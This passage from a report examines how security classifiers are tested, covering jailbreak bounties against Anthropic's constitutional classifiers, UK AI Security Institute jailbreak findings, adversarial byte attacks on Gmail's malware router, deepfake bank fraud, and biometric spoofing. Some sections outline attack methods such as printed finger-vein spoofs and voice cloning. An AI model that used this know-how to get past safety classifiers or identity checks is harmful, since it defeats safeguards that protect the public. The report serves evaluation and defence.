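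The increase of 0.38 percentage points is also uncertain, because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. Presumably, each further subject adds harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

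The prototype's attackers tried to get it to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. An automated grader compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards. Of the 113 reports they submitted, nine had answers to more than six questions with at least half of that model's detail, but none had answers to all ten. When the grader required similar detail, no report had answers to more than five.

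In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

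### The cheaper successor

For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They also rebuilt the first-generation system for comparison:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computation, first generation = 100 | Production traffic refused |
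|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation on the traffic of its model Claude Opus 4. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, since a newer second-stage classifier alone cut the system's computation to a third of the exchange classifier's.

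The gain in security is harder to establish from so few successes. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the first generation's rate, which is better evidence than the last row alone. This comparison is still imperfect because, for the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria.

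In its article, Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the rebuilt first-generation system. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic in which the system classified conversations without interfering. It includes any real attacks the system flagged, so the system would probably refuse a somewhat smaller share of harmless requests.

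Probes also seem to make different mistakes from separate classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, averaging the scores of a probe and a small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two separate classifiers did together. Anthropic says an attacker would find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its answers. These recordings can't test that claim because none of the attacks were designed to fool the probe. Detectors of altered pictures also looked strong until they faced attacks designed to evade them. The later red-team test did include the probe, but participants could only send queries, without access to the activations.

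### Results from 2026 models and the UK institute

A system can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In the June 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes classifiers that do this with cybersecurity requests, handing them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skill, which shows that the classifiers recognise ordinary cyber tasks. The test tasks were presumably not disguised, so this result, like a false match rate, is little evidence of how well the classifiers would resist a determined attacker.

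In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Its classifiers still block some harmless requests. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. The company found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", though less serious ones may exist. Developers and attackers don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed one shortly after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic denied it was real.

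The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests several companies' systems with its own experts. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The report also compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second, about 40 times as long.

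The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The report supports a narrower claim, because it compares only two systems and the tests involved different tasks. Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second test required a new jailbreak. The ratio therefore depends partly on what others had already published about the first system.

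Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that models whose parameters anyone can download are 15 times easier to compromise. The institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2$ = 0.097, so ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put into them.

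The institute later tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the test doesn't show how strong the updated ones are.

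### What hours without a success show

If participants found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the calculation used for masks that never succeed would apply here too. The prototype's 4,720 hours of testing without one would rule out a rate above roughly one per 1,600 hours, which is about a month's work for ten people. The 4,720 hours is a rough estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it relies partly on participants' own reports.

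A test that finds no successful attacks is also weak evidence that one system is stronger than another. If the true rate were one success per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, a 4,720-hour test would still find none about 28% of the time.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because a hundred people working one hour each aren't equivalent to one person working a hundred hours. The prototype's active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. In the later tests, people who found universal jailbreaks in the rebuilt first-generation system reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one person who found a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier reported spending 100. Many of the prototype's attackers may have stopped before they had worked long enough to find one.

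Attackers' skill matters at least as much as the time they spend. The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade produced no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist a well-equipped group.

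Bounties also influence who takes part and what they look for. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to test the prototype, choosing them partly for their ethical judgement. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the company's May 2025 programme as invite-only. Selecting participants this way is sensible when the subject is weapons, but it excludes some of the people the classifier is meant to stop. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also choose not to report it if it is worth more than the reward.

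Participants testing the prototype could earn their payment with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. They also found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and they think many of the answers were less useful than their scores implied.

Some features of the tests helped the attackers. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the public challenge, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and close gaps. However, the hours spent in the tests measure only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. One that takes 100 hours to find may take a second person only minutes to copy.

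The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, arguing that one that answers only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply that making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker is unlikely to get detailed answers for all of them. If he has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, he gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the steps may not be independent, and an attacker who already knows most of them needs only the few answers he lacks. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers with some training, and requiring a universal jailbreak makes the most sense when the attacker is a complete beginner.

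### Why text has no agreed budget

Limiting how many words an attacker can change would be of little use, because changing a single word can reverse a request's meaning, while a paraphrase can change many words and keep the meaning the same. The attacker also has no original request to stay close to and needs only an answer he can use.

Red-team tests therefore require the answer to contain a certain amount of harmful detail, instead of limiting the input. This standard can account for attacks that make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way may receive wrong instructions.

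Testers still have to choose how much detail to require, however, and the prototype's results changed considerably between requiring half the detail and requiring similar detail. The grader is also a language model that makes mistakes. In the public challenge it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. Two laboratories with different questions, graders or standards could report different results for the same classifier, and there is no common scale like epsilon for comparing them.

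### A malware filter in Gmail

Limits on how much an attacker may change an input are also hard to justify for malware. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that counting changes makes sense when a person judges what the input really is or also sees it. Neither applies to malware. They still count changed bytes, to compare defences and to show how few bytes an attack needs to change.

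Their study examines the system that checks Gmail attachments. A quick scan looks for known malware, a router identifies the file type, and a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs, then examines the file. One of the routers was Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on it. Its developers had never claimed that it would resist deliberate attack. An attacker who fools the router doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, because the file never reaches that scanner.

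Nasr and colleagues first altered files without requiring that they still work. Changing five bytes per file was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 files of 113 types. They then tested seven common formats, allowing only changes that left a file working. Changing thirteen bytes per file, less than 1% of what Magika reads, made it misidentify 90% of these files, and more changes raised this to 100%. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. This required further alterations, which might make a recipient less likely to open the file.

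To protect Gmail, they looked for a private version of the router that attacks computed on public or substitute models would not fool. Most of the defences they tried gave way once the attacker trained enough substitutes:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining with a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute, and much more with several |
| Reading different parts of the file | Over 90% success with many substitutes |
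| Adversarial training | Nearly 100% success beyond the trained budget, and ordinary accuracy below 90% at a budget of 15 bytes |
| Making the public model's gradients differ from the private one's | Attacks improved as the attacker trained more substitutes |
| Scrambling the input with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes and 512 substitutes |

Google adopted the last one. Before the classifier reads a file, a program scrambles the selected bytes in blocks of 16, using a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard encryption method. One round preserves enough of the pattern for the private classifier to learn from, whereas full encryption would make the bytes look random and leave nothing to learn. A substitute classifier trained with another key learns different patterns, so attacks built against it work poorly on the private one. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond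 per file.

A real attacker might exceed the 20%, since nothing stops him from changing more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that large random changes can also cause errors, and that an attacker who queries the private classifier directly does better than one who relies on substitutes. Someone who obtained the classifier's parameters and key could still attack it white-box. Google can replace a leaked key, but it would have to retrain the classifier on files scrambled with the new one.

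## Attacks on systems in public use

Testers in a red-team test or certification trial know how many attacks they made and how many succeeded. Nobody has those figures for real attacks, since a bank may not discover for months, if ever, that an impostor has fooled it. The public learns of such attacks from prosecutions, police announcements, regulators' alerts and security companies' counts, each covering a different part of the total.

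### What banks reported to the US Treasury

The US Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN (2024), warned banks in November 2024 about fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, video or sound made or altered with AI. The warning drew partly on banks' mandatory reports of suspicious activity, in which banks had mentioned suspected deepfakes more often since 2023. The schemes often involved forged identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts this way and used them to launder money from other frauds.

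Many of the reported forgeries had passed the first check. Banks often discovered them only when they reviewed an application again or noticed unusual account activity, such as money sent abroad as soon as it arrived. Sometimes the applicant's photograph turned up in an online gallery of computer-generated faces. FinCEN did not say how large the increase was, and a bank can report a suspicion without proving that AI made the picture. FinCEN asked banks to include a common search term in future reports, which should make them easier to count.

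### Accounts opened with altered faces

Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that a man from Amsterdam opened 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. He submitted selfies that blended his own face with the one on the identity document, and in some applications he also altered the photograph on the document. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended.

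The geometry of embeddings helps to explain why a blended face can match. If the embeddings of two people have a cosine similarity of $s$, an embedding exactly halfway between them has the same similarity to both:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

For two strangers with a similarity of 0.1, this gives 0.74, which is above the threshold of 0.60 in the earlier bank login example. A real blend is unlikely to fall exactly halfway, but the margin leaves plenty of room for error.

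Opening an account is also easier to attack than logging in to one. The bank has no stored face template for a new applicant, so it compares the selfie with the photo on a document. The applicant supplies both, so a forger can alter the two pictures until they match.

The bank began its investigation after finding an account with a woman's passport and a man's selfie, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. Anyone who compared the two pictures would probably have noticed the mismatch, so it seems nobody had compared them before. A crude mistake exposed this scheme, so more careful fraudsters may have escaped notice.

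Hong Kong police have released some information on attempts as well as successes. RTHK (2023) reported the first arrests there for using face swaps to take out loans. The group had made dozens of attempts, but the successful applications were worth only HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). Later groups had more success. Ma reports in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that one group altered the photographs on lost identity cards and opened accounts in 30 of 44 attempts. Another made 23 applications to seven banks and payment services and opened 19 accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*.

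Those success rates of 68% and 83% don't apply to attacks in general, because the police can count only the applications they trace to a group, and they are more likely to trace a group that opened accounts than one that every bank turned away.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2026, confirms that the 19 accounts passed the banks' face checks, but calls the banks' existing measures "effective at validating customers' identities". That claim is hard to reconcile with this group's record, though it may be true of ordinary applicants. The government plans to let banks read the chip in the identity card and check the data against immigration records. A forger would then no longer control both pictures and would have to imitate the cardholder's real face.

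Police in the Indian state of Gujarat accuse a gang of using AI to turn still photographs into videos of people blinking, then showing the videos on a screen to pass live face checks. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that the gang could then change the phone numbers linked to victims' records in Aadhaar, the national identity system. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that the gang used the new numbers to open bank accounts and apply for loans. If the allegations are true, this was a replay attack, an old form of presentation attack. An attacker used to need a video of the victim blinking, but now a photograph from social media is enough.

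Spanish police arrested a man who had appeared on a certificate provider's video calls with a forged identity card while software changed his face to match it. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports that he made 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people, until the software briefly failed and showed his real face.

| Case | What the attackers used | Known attempts | Known successes |
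|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, reported in 2023 | Face swaps, with lost identity cards | Dozens of loan applications | Applications worth HK$200,000 |
| Hong Kong, eight arrests | Altered photographs on lost identity cards | 44 account applications | 30 |
| Hong Kong, 22 or 23 arrests | The same, with matching selfies | 23 account applications | 19 |
| Netherlands, conviction | Blended selfies and altered documents | Not reported | 47 accounts |
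| India, seven arrests | Animated photographs shown on a screen | Not reported | Not reported |
| Spain, one arrest | A live face swap on video calls | 38 | Not disclosed |

### Age checks

A face check for age is easier to fool than a bank's because it doesn't have to match a particular person. A minor can use any face that the software judges to be adult, so the check's security depends on presentation attack detection (PAD). In July 2025, when new UK rules required age checks for pornography and some other material, the magazine PC Gamer reported passing the face scan of the chat service Discord with a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. This shows that the weakness existed at the time, but not how many minors used it.

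### Why PAD misses injected video

In an injection attack, software sends the bank a video in place of the camera's picture, so there is no mask or screen for PAD to detect. If the video is a genuine recording of the victim, a PAD program would be correct to classify it as showing a live person, but it would be a mistake to infer that she is in front of the camera now. A deepfake may contain flaws that a program can detect, but not necessarily the ones PAD is designed to detect.

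Injection detection therefore examines where the picture came from. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* and Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* outline the main checks. The software looks for signs that the device is an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, or that somebody has modified the phone or the bank's app. It also tries to establish whether the pictures come from a physical camera or a program posing as one, and whether anything has replaced them on their way through the app.

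Other clues come from the whole session. The device or its location may not match the identity document, or activity on several new accounts may suggest that one person controls them. FinCEN adds that an applicant with a forged identity may try to avoid a live check by claiming repeated technical trouble or asking to communicate another way.

None of these clues is conclusive. An honest customer may use webcam software to blur her background, or apply while travelling. Most of the checks also run on the attacker's own device, and the attacker can try to falsify what it reports. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, notes that a phone app can usually learn more about the device than a web page can. A bank that protects its app but also accepts applications through a browser may therefore just send attackers to the browser. Laboratories can test injection detection under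 CEN/TS 18099, but Haider says the FIDO Alliance's published requirements for face verification don't oblige them to.

According to Biometric Update, Victor Mendez of Verifyo, another vendor, proposes to stop relying on the camera. Instead, the customer would present data that a trusted issuer has signed cryptographically, and the bank would check the signature, which a deepfake can't forge. But the issuer must first establish who the customer is, and the man in Spain was attacking that step to get digital certificates in other people's names.

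### Deepfake detectors on material from the internet

A service can also search the picture itself for traces of AI. Developers usually test such detectors on public collections of deepfakes, but the detectors have done much worse on material that people circulate. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the best-known test on such material, uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of sound and 1,975 images gathered from social media and from users of a detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages.

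The AUC (also called AUROC) of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for sound and 45% lower for images on the new material than on earlier collections. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a detector that started at 0.95 and lost 45% would score 0.52. Commercial detectors and open-source ones trained further on the new material did better, but neither matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts.

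For the images, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 82% accuracy for the best commercial detector and 61% to 69% for three retrained open-source models. It counts 1,191 fakes and 759 genuine pictures in the collection, so labelling every picture fake would be right about 61% of the time. By this measure, the weakest retrained model had learned almost nothing useful. In the same paper, a simple open-source method that had scored 63% in the original test reached 81%, only one percentage point below the best commercial detector. The way testers set up a detector evidently accounts for some of the poor results.

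Other tests broadly agree. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and concluded that those from universities and government weren't ready for direct use, although a few commercial tools did fairly well on images. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%. They generated their 500,000 pictures themselves rather than collecting them from the internet, and their code is published under the name of Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. Their most practical finding is that ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could significantly weaken a detector, since pictures on the internet have often gone through both.

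High scores on the older collections may always have been weak evidence that a detector can recognise fakes. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts, such as a presentation attack detection (PAD) network learning to recognise the frame of a tablet. To look for such shortcuts, the paper fits a linear classifier to the internal representations of a general-purpose model not trained to detect fakes. If that classifier can separate the fakes in a collection from the genuine items, a specialised detector's high score on the same collection is poor evidence of forensic skill.

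A bank can't apply these percentages directly to its customers' selfies. It controls how customers take the picture and can also check the device, whereas a social media company receives a copy that may have passed through several other sites. The deepfakes in these collections had to convince people, while a fraudster's must match a particular identity document. However, about six in ten of the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were fake. The share among a bank's applicants is presumably far smaller, so most of the alarms raised by a detector that is right 82% of the time would be false.

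### What the published counts measure

Some of the most quoted figures on real attacks come from companies that sell defences. Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance* repeats a claim by the British company iProov that injection attacks rose by 1,151% in a year, to about 12.5 times the earlier number. The article doesn't give the number of attacks or the number of checks the company carried out.

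A vendor can count only the attacks it recognises. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of attempts in two years, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the shares that the vendor detected, the reported count grows by a factor of

$$\frac{N_2 \, d_2}{N_1 \, d_1}$$

If attack attempts doubled while a better detector raised the detected share from 8% to 50%, the number of detected attacks would rise 12.5-fold. It would rise just as much if the vendor had 12.5 times as many customers and attacks per customer stayed the same. iProov may have seen a real surge, but the percentage alone doesn't rule out either of these explanations.

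Vendors' figures also get repeated from source to source until they are hard to check. Biometric Update quotes Mendez as saying that "NISA", presumably the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, found injection attacks to be about five times as frequent as presentation attacks in 2022. Even if the quotation is accurate, the comparison is doubtful, because a company that watches for virtual cameras will find injections, while a good mask may pass unrecorded.

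Official counts have the opposite problem. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), the police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026 and no deepfake-related scams. That category may cover only some uses of deepfakes. Earlier official figures, reported in The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, concerned video scams, including one in which a fake finance chief persuaded an employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. The 2026 statistics have no separate heading for forged faces in bank applications, and the government says the police keep no breakdown of the main methods of identity fraud. The zero is therefore weak evidence that such applications have stopped.

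A broader definition gives a very different figure. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* reports Interpol's figure that AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025. That could include scam emails written by a chatbot, which don't involve fooling a classifier. The same article cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims noticed a deepfake or other AI, which leaves out victims who never noticed the fake. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that researchers from the verification company Persona and the University at Buffalo proposed a common vocabulary for selfie fraud in September 2026. If banks and police adopted one, they would at least be counting the same things.

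### Computed adversarial examples in real incidents

In all six cases in the table, the attackers used a likeness of a person: a swapped or blended face, an altered document photograph or a video on a screen. Neither the police nor the courts described a picture computed to exploit a network's errors. Six cases are far too few to estimate how common such pictures are. Even if the six were a random sample of all attacks, such pictures could make up as much as 39% of attacks, according to the formula used earlier for masks that never succeed.

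Investigators might not notice that an image had been altered to fool a classifier. A selfie looks ordinary when each pixel value has changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If a bank later found that an account opened with such a selfie was fraudulent, it would probably blame a stolen photograph. The clearest evidence would be attack software on a suspect's computer, if the police knew what to look for.

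Still, fraudsters probably seldom use this method against face checks. Face swaps and masks need no substitute model and don't depend on the errors of one particular network. The two later Hong Kong groups got most of their known applications through with altered photographs, so they had little to gain from a more sophisticated method.

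## Claims that a system cannot be imitated or fooled

Companies more often advertise narrow claims that may well be true, such as that a stranger's face will hardly ever match the user's or that no two people have the same voice, than promise outright that nobody can fool their product. Customers, journalists or the companies themselves can then mistake these claims for proof that the system resists deliberate attack.

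### A false match rate offered as resistance to attack

Apple introduced Face ID, its face login, with the iPhone X in 2017. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that "a random person in the population" could unlock someone's phone at less than one in 1,000,000. The phone requires the passcode after five failed attempts, so a stranger's chance over all five is below about one in 200,000. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance at up to one in 500,000 per attempt when the owner has enrolled two appearances.

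These are false match rates, and Apple says the chance of a false match is higher for twins and siblings who look like the owner, and among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Apple advises anyone worried about this to use a passcode. In an early test, The Wall Street Journal unlocked a phone with the help of identical triplets aged eight, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) describes videos in which two brothers seem to unlock the same phone. The one-in-a-million figure applies to random strangers, so these cases don't contradict it.

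The figure is misleading when people use it to compare security. Apple gives a rate of one in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint login, which is 20 times the rate for Face ID. According to Bkav (2017), a Vietnamese security company, Apple claimed that Face ID was the more secure of the two. That is true against a stranger who tries his own face or finger. But the rates don't show that a face is 20 times harder to forge than a fingerprint, because false match tests don't include people wearing masks.

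Apple gives no rate for how often masks fool Face ID. It says that Face ID is "designed to protect against spoofing by masks or other techniques", which is an aim, not a measured result.

### A pass on known attacks taken for a pass on all attacks

At the iPhone X launch, Apple's senior vice president Phil Schiller said that engineers had worked with Hollywood mask makers and make-up artists, and had trained Face ID's neural network on their masks. As Wired's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID* (2017) points out, he never said that all of those masks had failed to fool Face ID. Even if they had, the result would apply only to similar masks.

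On 10 November 2017, a week after the phone went on sale, Bkav released a video in which a mask appeared to unlock it. The mask had a 3D-printed plastic frame, paper tape for skin, a silicone nose, and flat printed pictures for the eyes and mouth. Bkav put the cost at about $150. It argued that Apple had trained the network on real faces and complete masks, so a face that was half real and half fake would confuse it. Bkav published no experiment to test this explanation, but it is plausible. The iris detector described earlier was trained on printouts and on textured lenses, but it missed 99% of printouts that showed a textured lens.

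Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017) cites a Reuters report that the mask seemed to work every time in several live demonstrations. But Bkav declined to enrol the owner and test the mask from scratch, saying it could take up to nine hours to refine it and find the right angle.

A fresh enrolment matters because, according to Apple, Face ID updates its stored data when a face nearly matches and someone then enters the passcode. Anyone who did this repeatedly with a mask might gradually train the phone to accept it. Bkav replied that it had never entered the passcode while making the mask. It did not explain how it had stayed within the limit of five failed attempts, and said that the limit mattered only in a real attack. Its staff could presumably have unlocked the phone with the owner's face between tries, which a thief can't do.

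On 27 November, Bkav presented a second mask, which cost about $200 and was made of stone powder with infrared pictures of the eyes. Bkav says the mask unlocked the phone immediately after the owner enrolled his face. This would answer the main objection, but Bkav ran and filmed the test itself and makes smartphones that compete with Apple's. According to KQED, the US broadcaster NPR could not independently verify the first video. Schneier (2017), in *Apple FaceID Hacked*, did not doubt that the attack was real but saw no cause for alarm.

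Bkav's masks are reasonable evidence that some mask could fool an iPhone X in 2017. They don't show how often such a mask would work, because Bkav didn't publish how many attempts it made, and they are weak evidence about phones with newer cameras and software.

### Uniqueness taken for secrecy

If a bodily trait is unique, another person is unlikely to match it by chance, but an attacker may still be able to copy it. Like a car's number plate, a trait can be unique and still be easy for others to observe.

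Vein scanners light a finger or palm with near-infrared light and record the pattern of blood vessels. The pattern differs even between identical twins, according to Sophos News' *Vein authentication beaten by wax hand and photograph* (2019). Advocates also argued that the pattern was secret because veins lie inside the body, whereas any camera can see a face and people leave fingerprints on things they touch.

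In 2014, Tome, Vanoni and Marcel, in *On the Vulnerability of Finger Vein Recognition to Spoofing*, tested whether a scanner would accept a printed copy. They worked at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and used pictures of 100 index fingers from 50 people:

1. They increased the contrast of each picture and smoothed out the noise.
2. They scaled it to the size of the real finger, surrounded it with black, and flipped it to allow for a mirror in the sensor.
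3. They printed it on thick paper with a laser printer and strengthened the outline with a whiteboard marker.
4. They held the print two centimetres from the sensor.

The method works because toner absorbs near-infrared light, so printed veins look dark to the sensor, as real veins do. The thick paper also reduced the light from the sensor's lamps to a suitable level.

The system accepted 86% of the prints, or 76% when it first evened out the contrast of every picture. Tome and colleagues had set the threshold so that the system accepted 4% of strangers and rejected 4% of genuine users. That is lenient, since NIST allows a login system to accept only one stranger in 10,000. A stricter threshold might have stopped more prints. The system also had no presentation attack detection (PAD).

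The vein pictures came from the same sensor that the researchers later attacked, and they used its output to improve their prints. An outsider would have neither advantage with a commercial product. Idiap Research Institute's *Biometric vein recognition under attack* adds that the sensor wasn't made by one of the main manufacturers. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim that vein patterns are secret. It showed only that the pattern was easy to forge once somebody had it.

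Jan Krissler, known as starbug, and Julian Albrecht tested whether vein patterns are secret, and presented their results in December 2018 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig. Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof biometric palm vein recognition system with inexpensive fake* reports that they removed the infrared filter from an ordinary SLR camera and took 2,500 pictures over 30 days to get a usable image of the veins. Krissler says the camera can be five metres away. They printed the pattern with a laser printer and covered it with beeswax to imitate tissue. Krissler says in Dormehl's *No vein, no gain* (2018) that these dummies fooled the latest systems from Fujitsu and Hitachi, the two major manufacturers. Both companies declined to comment.

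The 30 days probably overstate the work that a second attacker would need. *Venenerkennung hacken*, the slides by Julian and starbug, lists the lens, exposure, filter and light source among the settings that affect the picture, and anyone who copies the method can start from known settings. However, the two men photographed their own hands, according to SC Magazine's *Researchers create wax hand to get around vein sensor tech*, so they could hold them at a good angle for as long as they liked. Krissler suggested that photographing someone at a press conference might work, but that is a guess.

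The slides include no success rate for the wax hand. Krissler acknowledged that measuring blood flow would expose the dummy, though he expected attackers to find a way round that too. Germany's BND intelligence service used vein recognition at its new headquarters, where a guard would presumably notice a visitor carrying a wax hand, but no one would be there to notice at an unattended cash machine.

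Irises are unique too, and an infrared camera can photograph them without touching the person. Phone makers adopted iris unlock even though a German magazine had fooled an iris scanner with a printed picture more than a decade earlier. Bkav says it showed in June 2017 that the iris scanner on Samsung's Galaxy S8 "can be bypassed easily", using copies made from photographs. It also says it prepared for two months and succeeded on its first try. First-try success matters to an attacker when a phone limits attempts, but an attack that takes two months to prepare is hard to call easy. Bkav does not say how many people's irises it copied or how far away the camera was.

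### Difficulty for a person taken for difficulty for a machine

When HSBC launched Voice ID, a telephone login system, in Britain in 2016, its head of retail banking said that "just like your fingerprint, your voice print is unique", according to The Guardian's *HSBC voice recognition system breached by customer's twin* (2017). The comparison is a weak assurance of security, because copied fingerprints have unlocked many products. HSBC also said the system checked more than 100 traits, including the size and shape of the caller's mouth.

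The shape of a person's mouth limits how well they can imitate another voice, but it doesn't limit synthetic speech. Checking many vocal traits doesn't help against synthetic speech, because a good copy of the whole sound will reproduce many of them at once.

In the first well-known test, in 2017, the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and his non-identical twin, Joe, tried to get into it by imitating his voice. IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother* (2017) reports that Joe gave the account details and date of birth and got in on his eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions and move money between accounts, but could not withdraw any. FinTech Futures' *Twins win in HSBC voice tricking sting* reports that a BBC researcher also failed on purpose 20 times in 12 minutes without being locked out.

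HSBC then limited callers to three attempts and changed other settings that it didn't specify. Joe's one success in eight tries suggests, very roughly, a 12.5% chance per try. If that is right and the tries are independent, he would get in about 66% of the time with eight tries and about 33% of the time with three. The new limit is useful because it would halve his chances, but it is still a weak defence against a twin, although few customers have a twin who would try to get into their account.

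Voice cloning lets many more people carry out the attack. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, the journalist Joseph Cox describes getting into a Lloyds Bank account this way in 2023. The bank's website told customers, "Your voice is like your fingerprint and unique to you". Cox uploaded about five minutes of his own recorded speech to a free service from the company ElevenLabs. He then rang the bank, gave a date of birth, and played the cloned voice saying "my voice is my password".

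Lloyds rejected the cloned voice several times. Cox then had the software read a longer text so that the rhythm sounded more natural, and the next version gave him access. He had already tried other voice services, but most struggled with his British accent. Lloyds said it was aware of the threat, was deploying countermeasures, and had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers.

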